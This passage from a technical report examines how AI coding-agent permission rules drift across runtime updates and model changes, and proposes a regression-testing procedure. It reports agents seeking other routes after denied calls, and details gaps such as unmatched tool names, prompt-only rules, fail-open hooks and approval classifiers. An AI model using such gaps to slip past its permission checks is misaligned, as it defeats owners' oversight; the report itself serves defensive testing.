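Until April 10, Claude Code ignored an entire settings file if it contained the name of a hook event it didn't recognize. If the team had added a hook for an event that only the newest version supported, a colleague with an older version would have lost every rule in that file, including the one that denies reading `.env`. The fix, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes as an improvement in resilience, keeps the rest of the file in force. It restores allow rules as well as deny rules, so it can make permissions looser or stricter depending on the file. A June 2026 fix reportedly did the same for managed settings, where one invalid entry had disabled the others. The fault is more serious there because managed settings usually hold the restrictions an organization wants on every machine.

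The July 18 release made hooks fail closed in one more situation. A hook can signal a block and also return structured output. When that output was malformed, Claude Code used to let some of the calls through, and now it blocks them.

Warnings have improved too. Claude Code still never matches the rule `Write(docs/**)` against an edit, but since July 14 it has shown a warning at startup that recommends `Edit` instead. *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, reports another warning, added in August, for allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, such as `Bash(git * main)`, because they cover more than they appear to. Anthropic's documentation had included that exact rule in a sample configuration in May, so an owner who copied the sample got a warning about it after the August update.

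These warnings don't change any decision, and they are easy to miss. Since October 26, Claude Code has shown each user a warning about a rule only once, unless the rule changes. If a developer dismisses the warning without changing the rule, it doesn't return. In unattended jobs, no one is there to read it.

### OpenCode's redesign

OpenCode used to have a `tools` setting that switched each tool on or off, alongside a separate permission setting. According to *v1.1.1* (2026), a summary on an independent OpenCode guide, the release of January 4 merged the first into the second and converted old files automatically:

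```
Before:  "tools":      { "bash": true,    "edit": false  }
After:   "permission": { "bash": "allow", "edit": "deny" }
```

A tool that was on becomes "allow" and a tool that was off becomes "deny", so this conversion is exact for the cases shown. The release also added patterns, which let owners make their policies much more precise by allowing some shell commands and denying others. Owners could also reduce the policy to a single "allow" for everything, which is recommended in the summary for users who trust the AI.

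The summary's example of the new patterns has this order:

```json
"bash": {
  "npm *": "allow",
  "git *": "allow",
  "rm *": "deny",
  "*": "ask"
}
```

According to the summary, OpenCode denies deletions with `rm` and asks about unlisted commands. But Barbaste and colleagues found in the July source code that OpenCode applies the last matching rule. The example's final `*` rule matches every command, so OpenCode would ask about all of them, and a person could approve a deletion that the owner meant to forbid. Either the order of precedence changed after January or the example was wrong from the beginning. In both cases, an owner who copied the example can fix the problem by moving the `*` line to the top.

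The redesign also affected programs that answer permission requests on a user's behalf. OpenCode renamed the event that announces a request and introduced a new address for the reply. A program that still listens for the old event name would never receive the request, so no person would see it. The call would probably wait, which is safe but can stall an overnight job. By version 2, OpenCode had changed the format again, to the list of actions, resources and effects that the team's translation uses.

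### Counting six days of changes

One can estimate how often updates change permission decisions by counting the Claude Code changelog entries that do so over a fixed period. From April 13 to 18, 2026, Anthropic published nine releases with 171 entries. An entry counts here if, for some user who has changed no settings, it changes the decision on at least one call the agent could already make. This excludes new tools, new settings that are off by default, display changes, and crashes.

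Nine of the 171 entries meet the rule, or about 5%.

| Direction | Entries | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 5 | Deny rules cover more forms of a command. An allow rule no longer covers a program's riskier options. More system directories get protection from deletion. Leaving the sandbox requires a prompt that was missing. Claude Code checks deny rules again after a hook has changed a call. |
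| Loosened | 3 | Two groups of low-risk shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode no longer prompts before starting a helper agent merely because the conversation is too long for the classifier. |
| Depends on the rule | 1 | Rules with Windows paths match the intended locations. |

The entries are spread over four of the nine releases, but five are in version 2.1.113 alone, so the count for a different week could be quite different. The count also leaves out a few borderline entries, such as one that made auto mode work with a newly released model and another that let the model start some built-in commands that only users could start before. Including such entries would raise the total to perhaps a dozen.

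No single owner would have been affected by all nine, because one entry applies only to Windows, another only to macOS, and others only to people who use auto mode or a certain type of hook. But an owner has to read the list to know which entries matter, and most of the 171 are about things like cursor movement, accented letters and session titles.

*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* covers a longer period, from May to July. It found 58 releases in 60 days, with 1,084 entries. About 90 of these, or about 8%, were related to security or permissions, but that count comes from a keyword search, so it can include entries that change no permission decisions and miss some that do. The analysis also warns that such counts are not defect rates, and that a public changelog doesn't reveal every experiment or undocumented change.

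Releases have continued at this pace. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 2.1.335 by December 3, 138 days after the `Edit(src/**)` change. The version number had risen by 121 in that time, although Anthropic skips some numbers.

### Other runtimes over ninety days

Anthropic's release notes list very small changes, so these figures partly measure how thorough the notes are. A vendor that summarized the same work as "improved permission checks" would have one entry instead of five. The count can't show that Claude Code's permissions are less stable than those of Codex or Gemini CLI.

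Comparing source code avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on what a vendor announces. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code they had kept from their April edition for eight runtimes with the July releases. They found that within those ninety days, Codex had adopted the names of Claude Code's hook events word for word, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, had added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format. Gemini CLI also lost a tool in that period, as mentioned earlier.

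They also observed that "behavioral policy" was generally shifting from prompt text to configuration, which can considerably change the policy that actually applies. For example, if a vendor replaces an instruction such as "ask before deleting files" with an enforced default, the runtime becomes stricter even if the owner's rules and the model's usual behavior stay the same.

Three of the general observations in the April edition needed substantial revision by July. They concerned how coding runtimes are built in general, so they can't be used to estimate how often permissions change. Comparing two editions would also miss a change that a vendor made in May and reversed in June. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that only Claude Code is changing this fast. The largest loosening of a default described so far is OpenCode's change from denying unlisted calls to allowing them.

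### Pinning a version

An owner who wants a rule to keep its meaning can stop updating the runtime, which programmers call pinning a version. Since June, Claude Code has had managed settings for the minimum and maximum required versions. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code does not start if its version is outside this range, and directs the user to the organization's own way of updating. If both settings name the same version, every developer in the organization uses the same code to match rules. This also prevents the mixture of old and new versions that was so costly for Knight Capital.

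But a pinned version also keeps its faults. A company that stayed on 2.1.212 to preserve the old reach of `Edit(src/**)` would have missed nine security-related changes among the 47 that Ishikawa counts in 2.1.214, including the repair of a permission check that failed in an older version of Windows PowerShell. Because the release notes are public, anyone could look up roughly where the unrepaired weaknesses are. In the six days in April, most of the entries that changed a decision made it stricter, so staying on an old version would on balance have left a looser policy in effect.

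The company can't choose individual changes from a release, either. Version 2.1.113 contains four of the tightenings counted above and one of the loosenings. The release of November 9 extended the path checks on some file commands and also let mods skip ask rules. Anthropic (2026) reports a similar mixture for July 20 to 24, with shell checks failing closed on more forms of command and the classifier in auto mode now handling several checks that used to open a prompt. Anthropic sometimes provides a switch that restores the old behavior, but neither Ishikawa nor the release notes mention one for the depth of `src/**`.

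Even a pinned version of Claude Code can change its behavior, because Anthropic can turn features on and off remotely through feature flags that Claude Code downloads. In April, for example, Anthropic introduced the PowerShell tool on Windows gradually, so two developers with the same version could have different tools. Since November, an owner can stop Claude Code from fetching the flags, and each feature then keeps its built-in default. However, this can make auto mode stricter. Its classifier normally runs on Anthropic's servers, and when fetching is off, Claude Code asks about or denies any call that the servers can't check, unless the owner switches back to the built-in classifier.

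Staying pinned to one version for longer also means more releases to consider at each update. At the release rate from May to July, a company that updates every two weeks has to consider about 14 releases at once, and one that updates every three months almost 90. With that many releases, it is much harder to find the one responsible if a call gets an unexpected decision.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a short range of permitted versions and move it regularly. The maximum is the newest version the owner has tested with the policy. The minimum is the oldest version without a known fault that affects the policy, so a team without Windows machines can ignore a PowerShell fix. When a serious fix appears, the minimum has to rise above the current maximum, and the owner must either test the new release immediately or accept it untested.

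The right choice depends on what the rules protect. If an untested update makes an allow rule too strict, developers lose some time to prompts, and an overnight job may fail. If the old version has a fault in its deny rules, the agent may read the secrets file, which is worse for most teams. I think those teams should install the fix first and repair their allow rules afterwards. Waiting makes more sense when a release also loosens a restriction the team relies on, as the mod change does for a team that uses mods and requires approval for every push. Such a team can still install the fix if it removes the mods until it has tested the release.

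## Model changes that alter a policy's effect

Pinning a runtime's version doesn't pin the model. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so either the team or the vendor can switch models without changing the client or the settings files.

Much of a native policy works the same way whichever model is running. A permission rule compares a tool call with a pattern, and a sandbox compares a file access with a list of paths. Neither check depends on the model, so D(r), the runtime's decision on an action r in the definition of a faithful translation, is the same for every model. If the translation is faithful for every possible call, it stays faithful even when a new model makes unusual calls.

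Few teams have that assurance, though. Most have tested only the kinds of calls their current model makes, and another model may make different ones. It may also get different tools or follow written instructions less closely. When a classifier makes the permission decision, D itself depends on a model.

### Different tools for different models

Some runtimes give different models different editing tools. According to OpenCode's *Tools*, supported GPT models get `patch`, and other models get `edit` and `write`. An `edit` call replaces text in one file, and a `write` call creates or overwrites a file. A single `patch` call can add, change, move and delete several files.

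Suppose a runtime matched its rules against these tool names, and a team had denied changes to `docs` with one rule for `edit` and one for `write`. After a switch to a GPT model, the agent would change files with `patch`, which neither rule would match. The runtime would then apply its default. If the default was to allow unlisted calls, the agent could change `docs`.

OpenCode avoids this problem because its `edit` permission covers all three tools, so the example team's rule for `src` applies whichever model is in use. OpenCode's earlier documentation describes the same coverage. However, a rule for an action called `write` would match none of the built-in tools, because they all use the action name `edit` for file changes.

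The same rules can still produce different results with different models. Suppose a task requires changes to `src/app.js` and `docs/guide.md`, and the team's rules permit only the first. A model with the `edit` tool makes two calls, and OpenCode allows one and denies the other. A GPT model may put both changes into one patch. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the whole operation is denied if any one path is denied. Both outcomes follow the policy, but the second also blocks the permitted change to `src/app.js`.

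A team's own code can reintroduce the original problem. OpenCode plugins can inspect a tool call before it runs, but a plugin that checks only for `edit` and `write` would miss patches. The same is true of an adapter that passes calls to a central policy engine. A team that uses both kinds of model has to test such code with each.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, a catalogue on OpenAI's server supplies each Codex model's instructions and determines its reasoning levels, how it calls tools, and which of two generations of helper-agent tools it gets. The agent writes to a running helper with a tool for sending messages in one generation and a tool for sending input in the other. A hook that checks only the first tool would miss calls to the second, and OpenAI can move a model from one generation to the other without releasing a new client.

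This change doesn't affect the team's Codex translation, because its permission profile limits file access and doesn't name any tools. But the catalogue can also affect how many agents run. At the highest reasoning level, "ultra", Codex automatically delegates parts of a task to helper agents, so a developer who selects it for better answers also gets more agents making calls.

### New command habits

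Even with the same tools, a new model may use the shell differently. Suppose the old model always ran the tests with `npm test`, and the new one uses `npx jest`, which runs the JavaScript test program Jest directly. The team's allow rule doesn't match the new command. Claude Code asks a person in Manual mode and denies the command in don't-ask mode. OpenCode denies it under the team's first rule. Codex runs it in the sandbox, as before. An overnight job that worked with the old model now fails in Claude Code and OpenCode, even though all three runtimes still treat any given command the same way.

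A prohibition has the opposite problem. If the new model reaches a forbidden result with a command that the deny rule doesn't match, the policy's default applies. A default of "deny" keeps the translation faithful, while "allow" loses the restriction. A policy that lists permitted commands and denies the rest therefore blocks the model's new commands even when the task is permitted, while one that lists forbidden commands and allows the rest lets them run even when the result is forbidden.

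Broad allow rules are a weak point even in the safer kind of policy. If the old model never added anything but a file name to `npm test`, the team may never have considered the other options that `Bash(npm test *)` allows. A new model might use them, and Claude Code would run the command without a prompt. The rule already allowed these options, but a test suite made from the old model's sessions would not have included them.

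*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models differ under a fixed policy. The researchers gave twelve models 89 command-line tasks, each first with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally under a strict policy. The strict policy made most of the file system read-only, limited network access to 205 listed domains plus the vendor's own, and prevented the agent from gaining further privileges. The operating system enforced these limits, and automatic probes confirmed before each run that they were active. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits.

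All twelve models completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy, though the amounts varied widely. To separate the model's effect from the runtime's, the researchers also ran two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, in each other's usual runtime.

| Model and runtime | Tasks solved, no restrictions | Tasks solved, strict policy | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
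| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | +98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | −20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |

In the two Codex rows, which have the same runtime and policy, Grok 4.5 lost fewer tasks than Luna, but its cost almost doubled. So a team that replaces one model with another can get quite different results from the same restrictions.

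More important for permission rules, the agents seldom gave up after a denial. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts and wrong solutions increased more. The researchers also read 200 runs in which Luna worked on two tasks under the strict policy. Almost all of the extra cost came from looking for another way to do the job, for instance by building a tool from source when the agent couldn't install it. An owner would often want this, but it means that a denied call is usually followed by different calls with the same purpose, which the policy also has to handle correctly. An operating system limit applies to all of these calls, but a rule that matches one form of a command may not.

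Davidovich and colleagues didn't test rules of that second kind, so their study is only indirect evidence about them. They ran each task just three times per condition and present the results as a spread, not a ranking. Including seven tasks that were impossible under the strict policy exaggerates the losses, which range from 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points without them.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

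The permission system does not enforce some rules. An owner writes them in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, or the vendor writes them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the runtime sends to the model. If the model does not follow such a rule, nothing blocks the call that breaks it.

The rules in system prompts can change within months. In April 2026, almost all the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied had a system prompt rule against committing code unless the user asked. By July, Claude Code, OpenCode and Nous Research's agent Hermes still had the rule, but Mistral Vibe had deleted it and now instructs the model on how to commit. Codex's instructions that month for GPT-5.2 forbade unrequested commits, while those for GPT-5.6 didn't contain the word "commit".

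A developer who switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in the same version of Codex therefore lost the rule. The example team is unaffected because its profile leaves `.git` read-only, so the commit fails anyway. A team that had made `.git` writable and relied on OpenAI's sentence would have lost its only protection without editing a file.

Barbaste and colleagues attribute the shift of such rules from prompts into configuration during 2026 to models learning the norms and runtimes gaining more controls. Mistral Vibe's planning mode, for example, used to depend on the prompt. Now, whichever model is used, the agent can write only to its plan file while planning, and it has to submit the plan for review before it returns to a mode that can change code.

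The paper's Codex example is weaker. It names a configuration flag as the successor to the commit rule, but also reports that the flag concerned how Codex attributes commits and was out of use by July. So nothing in the configuration replaced the rule; OpenAI just removed it from the prompt. When a vendor announces that a rule has moved into configuration, a policy owner should find the setting and test it before deleting their own version of the rule.

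Owners can also replace an instruction with an enforced setting. Instead of writing "stay inside the project" in an instruction file, they can use a Claude Code setting from October 30. According to Anthropic, it makes the built-in editing tools reject paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. Shell commands still need the sandbox to keep them within those directories.

A prompt can also describe enforcement that doesn't exist. According to the editing tool description that OpenCode gives the model, an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. A model that follows the description will read every file before editing it, so a test with that model appears to confirm that the rule is enforced. Another model may edit a file without reading it, and the edit will go through.

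Changing the model can change the wording of the rules it receives as well as how well it follows them. OpenCode picks one of nine base prompts based on the model's name. Hermes sends its strictest instructions on tool use to GPT, Gemini and several other model families, but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they had seen in particular models.

There is a little direct evidence on how well different models follow the same instruction. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) manually gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts through the web interface, running each one three to five times. The prompts contained explicit requirements, such as returning only code or using a strict data format. Some models added explanations when asked for only code, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. Results were more stable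 for database and login functions than for structured data.

In one case, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, though the model's name hadn't changed. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change on Anthropic's side. The difference could also be chance, since identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. The study tested written code and its format, not permissions or agents with tools. It supports only the narrow point that an explicit instruction that works with one model may not work with another from the same company.

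### Approval classifiers are models too

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, or Guardian, differ in which calls they handle and in what they see.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it decides | Calls that the rules and built-in allowances leave open | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that need approval |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output |
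| What it doesn't see | The agent's explanations and tool output | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| After repeated denials | Claude Code goes back to asking a person | Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews |

Tool output can give a reviewer evidence that an action is reasonable, such as an error message that explains why the agent wants to reinstall a package. But it can also contain hostile text from a web page, which is why Anthropic removes tool output. Codex's reviewer also reads the agent's messages to the user. If the team replaces the agent's model, the wording of those messages changes, and the reviewer might reach a different decision on the same action without any change to the reviewer itself.

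According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and instructs it not to pursue the same result in another way. The agent should find a safer alternative or ask the user. That instruction is a prompt-only rule, so whether the agent follows it depends on its model, but the sandbox continues to block the original action. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

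Because Auto-review fails closed, slow servers at OpenAI can leave some work unfinished. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Claude Code used to be less strict. According to Anthropic, until November 6, sessions with telemetry or feature flags switched off fell back on the built-in classifier when the server couldn't check a call. Since then, Claude Code has asked about or denied such calls in those sessions. The change doesn't apply to sessions through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Until November 3, the main view also showed nothing when the check had no answer for a helper agent's call, so a developer might have found a task unfinished with no indication of the cause.

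Either classifier can change while the client stays the same. Auto mode's check normally runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can replace the model or revise its instructions. The default policy for Codex's reviewer is public in the source code, so an owner can follow changes to the wording, and an organization can replace part of it with its own text. However, OpenAI runs the model that applies the policy and can change that model without a client update.

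Switching to a better reviewer model can loosen a policy for particular calls, though most users would consider the change an improvement. OpenAI reported running Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning, and found in its evaluations that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognizing what the user wanted. Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them, so a stronger model might refuse some actions that the earlier model approved and approve others that the earlier model refused.

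OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee". When too many ordinary actions need review, it recommends that owners adjust the sandbox and add narrow rules rather than teach the reviewer to approve those actions. It also warns that broad rules can remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

In OpenHands, changing an agent's model can also change how its actions are rated for risk, because one of the security analyzers uses the agent's own model to rate each action it proposes. A new model might give a low rating to an action that the old one rated high, and OpenHands would then no longer prompt a person about it. Owners can limit this by combining the analyzer with others that match fixed patterns. OpenHands uses the most severe rating from the group and counts a broken analyzer as "high", so a low rating from the model can't override a higher one from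 a fixed pattern.

### Swaps that nobody requested

These effects are harder to manage because the model can change without the owner deciding to change it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code and also moved users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice. The change was immediate on the Pro and Max plans. On the Team and Enterprise plans, it happens when the organization allows the new model. Developers can switch back to 5.1 with a command, but they have to notice the change first.

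Gemini CLI can change models within a session. Barbaste and colleagues describe a router that sends each request to one of several Gemini models, sometimes after a classifier evaluates it. Between April and July, the router's default models moved up one generation. A developer who tested a policy in April and again in July may have tested it on different models under the same settings.

Fallback models are harder to spot. Anthropic's safety classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5 for content with dangerous uses, for example in computer security, and by default Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests they flag. Davidovich and colleagues kept this default because customers would get it. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests they sent to Fable 5. It answered every request in 12.9% of the runs, and most of the other affected runs mixed the two models. The agent did not detect the switch.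 The benchmark includes security tasks, so a team building an online shop would probably see fewer fallbacks. The researchers could count the fallbacks only because their connection to the models recorded which model answered each request, whereas a log of the selected model would have listed Fable 5 throughout.

Users can set Claude Code's "Switch models when a message is flagged" option to ask each time. Since November 4, helper agents under that setting have stopped instead of switching. Restricting the list of available models is a less reliable way to control switching. Before October 30, a flagged request could end in a refusal if the organization's restrictions left only an older Opus model, or none. Claude Code now retries such a request on another model.

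Sometimes a team wants a new model but not the runtime update it requires. Davidovich and colleagues ran Anthropic's other models in Claude Code 2.1.206 but used 2.1.220 for Claude Opus 5, which Claude Code didn't recognize before version 2.1.219. A team that made the same upgrade would also get a change from version 2.1.214 that affects which files `Edit(src/**)` covers. If the agent then started to ask about edits it used to make freely, the cause could be the new model's behavior or the new matching code. The team can check which by running the old model in the new version before switching models.

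### What the team's rules guarantee for any model

The table divides the team's Claude Code translation into decisions that don't depend on the model and behavior that does. It applies when the sandbox is running and the runtime version stays the same.

| Declared rule | Same for every model | Can change with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never read `.env` | The deny rule stops the file tools, and the sandbox stops shell commands | How often the agent tries, and what it does after a denial |
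| Edit files in `src` | The allow rule covers all built-in editing tools | Whether the agent edits with those tools or through the shell |
| Run the tests | Commands that match `npm test *` run without a prompt | Whether the agent writes the command that way, and with which options |
| Ask before pushing | A command that matches `git push *` goes to a person, even in auto mode | Whether the agent pushes with a command that matches |
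| Deny everything else | In Manual mode, a person decides on unlisted shell commands and edits | In auto mode, the classifier's decision |

Only the protection of `.env` works however the agent writes its call, because the operating system applies the limit to any program that opens the file. The rule on pushing guarantees a prompt only for commands written in a certain form, but the team wanted one for every push. A central enforcement point could cover every push by any model by withholding the repository's key until a person approves.

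## Checking a policy again after every change

Runtime updates, renamed tools and new models can all change what an unchanged policy does, so the team needs tests it can repeat after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen test suite, a small set of cases that covers the core work and previous failures. The suite runs automatically when the model or prompt template changes. The owner compares the results with those of the previous version and accepts the change or rolls it back.

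For agent permissions, the procedure could have seven steps:

1. Record the versions of the policy, translator, runtime, tools and model.
2. List the tools the new system offers, and flag any that no rule covers.
3. Send the same fixed requests to the old and the new system.
4. Compare each new decision with the correct one and with the old one.
5. Check what happened to the files and on the network.
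6. Give the new version to a few developers first.
7. Keep a way back to the old version.

If the policy text or the translator has changed, the team also has to repeat the translation validation before it starts on step 3.

### A record of what is running

The record can be a short file that the team saves with the test results:

```
policy       commit 8c41
translator   version 12
runtime      Claude Code 2.1.335
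settings     Manual mode, sandbox running, feature flags off
tools        names, descriptions and inputs in tools.json
model        Claude Fable 5.2
```

When a test fails, the team can compare this record with the last good one to find out what changed. If only one line differs, the cause is usually clear. If the runtime and the model changed together, the team has to test them separately.

Some parts, such as the approval classifier on Anthropic's servers, have no version number that the owner can read. The overnight failure in the test by Chishti and colleagues suggests that a model's name isn't a fully reliable sign of whether the model has changed either. Running a small part of the suite every night therefore makes sense, even if the record hasn't changed.

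### Tools that no rule covers

The second step compares two lists:

```
offered = tools that the new runtime gives the model
covered = tools that the team has mapped to a declared action

offered but not covered:  new tools, which get the runtime's default
covered but not offered:  removed or renamed tools, whose rules match nothing
```

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes what can happen without this check. He wrote a hook for the coding agent Bob Shell, meant to keep edits within two source directories. The agent completed its task and the test passed, but the list of tool calls showed that neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached the hook to the tool `write_file`, and the agent had used `apply_diff`. He then extended the hook to four editing tools, but it blocked an edit that the policy allowed because the documented field for the call's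 inputs wasn't there.

Testing one permitted and one forbidden edit with each editing tool would have revealed both faults. The list of tools therefore has to include each tool's inputs, so that the team also notices when an input field changes but the tool's name stays the same.

Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code loads some of its tools only later in a session, so the team can't rely on a tool list from the start. It is safer to collect the tool definitions from everything the runtime sends to the model during a varied session.

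Even a covered tool may not give a rule the information it needs. Shaw (2026) built a permission system called Oathpost and tested it in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*. Oathpost applies one policy at four places: inside the agent's program, at a gateway for MCP tools, at a web proxy, and in a coding agent's hook. If the policy lets an agent contact only certain web addresses, but nobody has configured the MCP gateway to work out the address from a tool call, Oathpost marks the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call. For every prohibition, the team therefore needs at least one test request that the rule denies at each place where the team expects it to work.

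### Ten requests for the team's policy

The table has three requests the policy allows, three it denies, one that needs a person, and three borderline ones. The test project contains a dummy `.env` with a recognizable value, and pushes go to a test repository.

| | Request | Correct decision | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `docs/guide.md` | Allow | The agent receives the text |
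| 2 | Edit `src/app.js` | Allow | The file has changed |
| 3 | Run `npm test` | Allow | The tests ran without a prompt |
| 4 | Read `.env` with the file tool | Deny | The dummy value appears nowhere in the session |
| 5 | Edit `docs/guide.md` | Deny | The file is unchanged |
| 6 | Call a harmless test tool that no rule mentions | Deny | The tool's own log is empty |
| 7 | Run `git push` | Ask | Nothing reaches the test repository before a person approves |
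| 8 | Run `npm test && git push` (borderline: two actions in one command) | Ask | As in row 7 |
| 9 | Edit `packages/shop/src/cart.js` (borderline: a different `src`) | Deny | The file is unchanged |
| 10 | Run a test that tries to open `.env` (borderline: an allowed command with a forbidden effect) | Allow the run, deny the read | The dummy value is not in the test's output |

The third column lists the decisions declared in the policy, which a particular runtime may not match. Claude Code in Manual mode asks about unlisted edits, so rows 5 and 9 would fail there every time. The team can note "ask" beside them as an accepted exception for Claude Code. Changing the correct decision to "ask" would hide the fact that the Claude Code translation is looser than the policy.

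To test the runtime separately from the model, the team needs to send the same tool calls each time. If the runtime accepts another model server, a small script can replace the model and return prepared calls. The team then runs the old and new versions of the runtime in identical containers. The test program records and refuses each permission prompt. In a second run of row 7, it instead approves the push to confirm that it goes through.

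A person has to write the column of correct decisions, because comparing two systems can't reveal an error they share. Shaw's system evaluates each request with two separately written policy engines and returns no decision if their answers differ. To test this, Shaw made 350 small, deliberate changes, one at a time, to the engines' code and the code they share. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines give different answers to at least one request. But five changes, all in the shared code, made both engines give the same wrong answer, and only comparison with an expected result written by hand revealed the error. An old and a new version of Claude Code share far more code than these two engines, so they probably share more errors too.

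### Examples inside Codex's rules

Codex lets an owner put some of these tests in the rule itself. The team's rule for pushing could become:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push", "git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status", "git pull"],
)
```

The `match` list contains commands the rule should cover, and `not_match` contains commands it shouldn't. According to OpenAI, Codex checks both lists when it loads the rules at startup. This catches an owner's mistakes, such as a misspelled word in the pattern. It should also catch some runtime changes, because the updated matching code has to process the old examples. Copying the rule to another project also copies its examples.

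The examples test only whether this one rule matches, not what Codex decides when several rules match. To check the combined decision, the team can run `codex execpolicy check` with all its rule files in both the old and new versions and compare the outputs. This would cover row 7 and part of row 8 in the table above.

### Checking more than the decision

A decision can be correct even when the request behind it is incomplete. In one of Shaw's experiments, the code at an enforcement point removed a tool call's inputs before requesting a decision. This fault affected 217 test cases. The decision was wrong in 120 of them but correct in the other 97, because the current policy didn't depend on the missing inputs. Only comparing the recorded request with the original call revealed the loss. If the team had such a fault and later added a rule that depended on the missing inputs, the rule would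 fail from the start.

Shaw's test setup therefore checks what happened independently of the enforcement point's own reports. One recorder captures the query and response that pass between the enforcement point and the policy engine, and a stand-in for the protected tool records whether it ran. The checks in the last column of the team's table use files and a test repository for the same purpose. For network access, the team can run a small web server at an address the policy forbids and look for connections in its log.

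The most serious fault Shaw found was in a check that ran before the hook consulted the policy. The check failed on certain valid inputs, so the policy engine never evaluated those calls and the hook recorded no decision. The hook still refused the calls in sessions that fail closed. In sessions that fail open, the coding agent's own permissions determined whether a call ran, and the only trace was an increase in a counter of missing records. Oathpost fails open by default, even for policies that its owner has set to block calls.

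The team should repeat row 4 with its policy engine switched off, if it uses one, and then again with the hook's script made to crash. The read should fail each time. After every test run, the team should also count the tool calls and the recorded decisions, since a call without a decision needs an explanation even if it did no harm.

### What the drift statistic measures

With hundreds of test requests, the team needs a summary of what changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for systems built on language models. It is the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old one, which the owner estimates from a fixed test set:

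```
D = requests with a different outcome / all requests tested
```

Suppose the team has expanded its ten requests to 200 and sends them to two versions of Claude Code. The table counts the decisions.

| | New: deny | New: ask | New: allow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: deny** | 69 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| **Old: ask** | 1 | 38 | 1 | 40 |
| **Old: allow** | 0 | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| **Total** | 70 | 42 | 88 | 200 |

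Six decisions changed, so D is 6/200, or 3%. Four of the changes are tightenings: three requests went from "allow" to "ask" and one from "ask" to "deny". The other two are loosenings. (Both versions denied 70 requests, so a chart of total denials would show no change at all.)

Whether to release the update depends on the two loosenings. An edit outside `src` that used to be denied now causes a prompt, which the team may accept because a person still decides. A form of push that used to cause a prompt now runs without one. That breaks a declared rule, so the team should hold the update back or block that form of push another way before releasing it. The four tightenings slow some developers down, but the team can fix them after the release. An update with a drift of 30% could be safer than this one if all 60 changes were tightenings.

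Abbas and colleagues use the statistic to find requests that someone should inspect. They don't treat a nonzero value as a failure, since an update may improve some outcomes, and they recommend reporting failures separately by severity. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the statistic on a real system.

D also depends on what is in the test set. If the team added 200 simple requests that both versions handle identically, D would fall from 3% to 1.5%, although the update would be just as unsafe. Abbas and colleagues suggest testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one. The team could draw the fresh set from recent sessions, which would include commands that a new model has started to use.

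The statistic misses some changes. Abbas and colleagues point out that it can't detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For permissions, this means a test run that was allowed before and after the update doesn't count as drift, even if it now runs outside the sandbox. The statistic also compares the versions only with each other, so a request that both decide wrongly counts as unchanged. And if each of ten updates changes 1% of the decisions, every comparison shows only a small change, but the total could approach 10%. The team should therefore also compare each version with the last one that somebody fully reviewed.

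### More cases for rules, more repetitions for models

Permission rules give the same answer every time, so repeating a test adds little. Shaw ran Oathpost's 186 included test cases five times and got identical results, none of which revealed the fault in the hook. Adding 1,360 generated cases revealed it in the first run. A rule test is therefore best judged by the kinds of request it covers, including every tool, every pattern, paths just inside and outside each boundary, missing inputs and combined commands.

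A test suite should also report what it didn't cover. Oathpost's policy engine could evaluate 1,540 requests, but Shaw's test program couldn't send 77% of them through the coding agent's hook, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the program. The suite listed each of these as untested, with a reason, rather than as a pass. Shaw also made 149 small changes to the code at the enforcement points, and the suite didn't detect 73 of them. Some of these were harmless, but others exposed gaps, such as a missing record of whose authority a call relied on.

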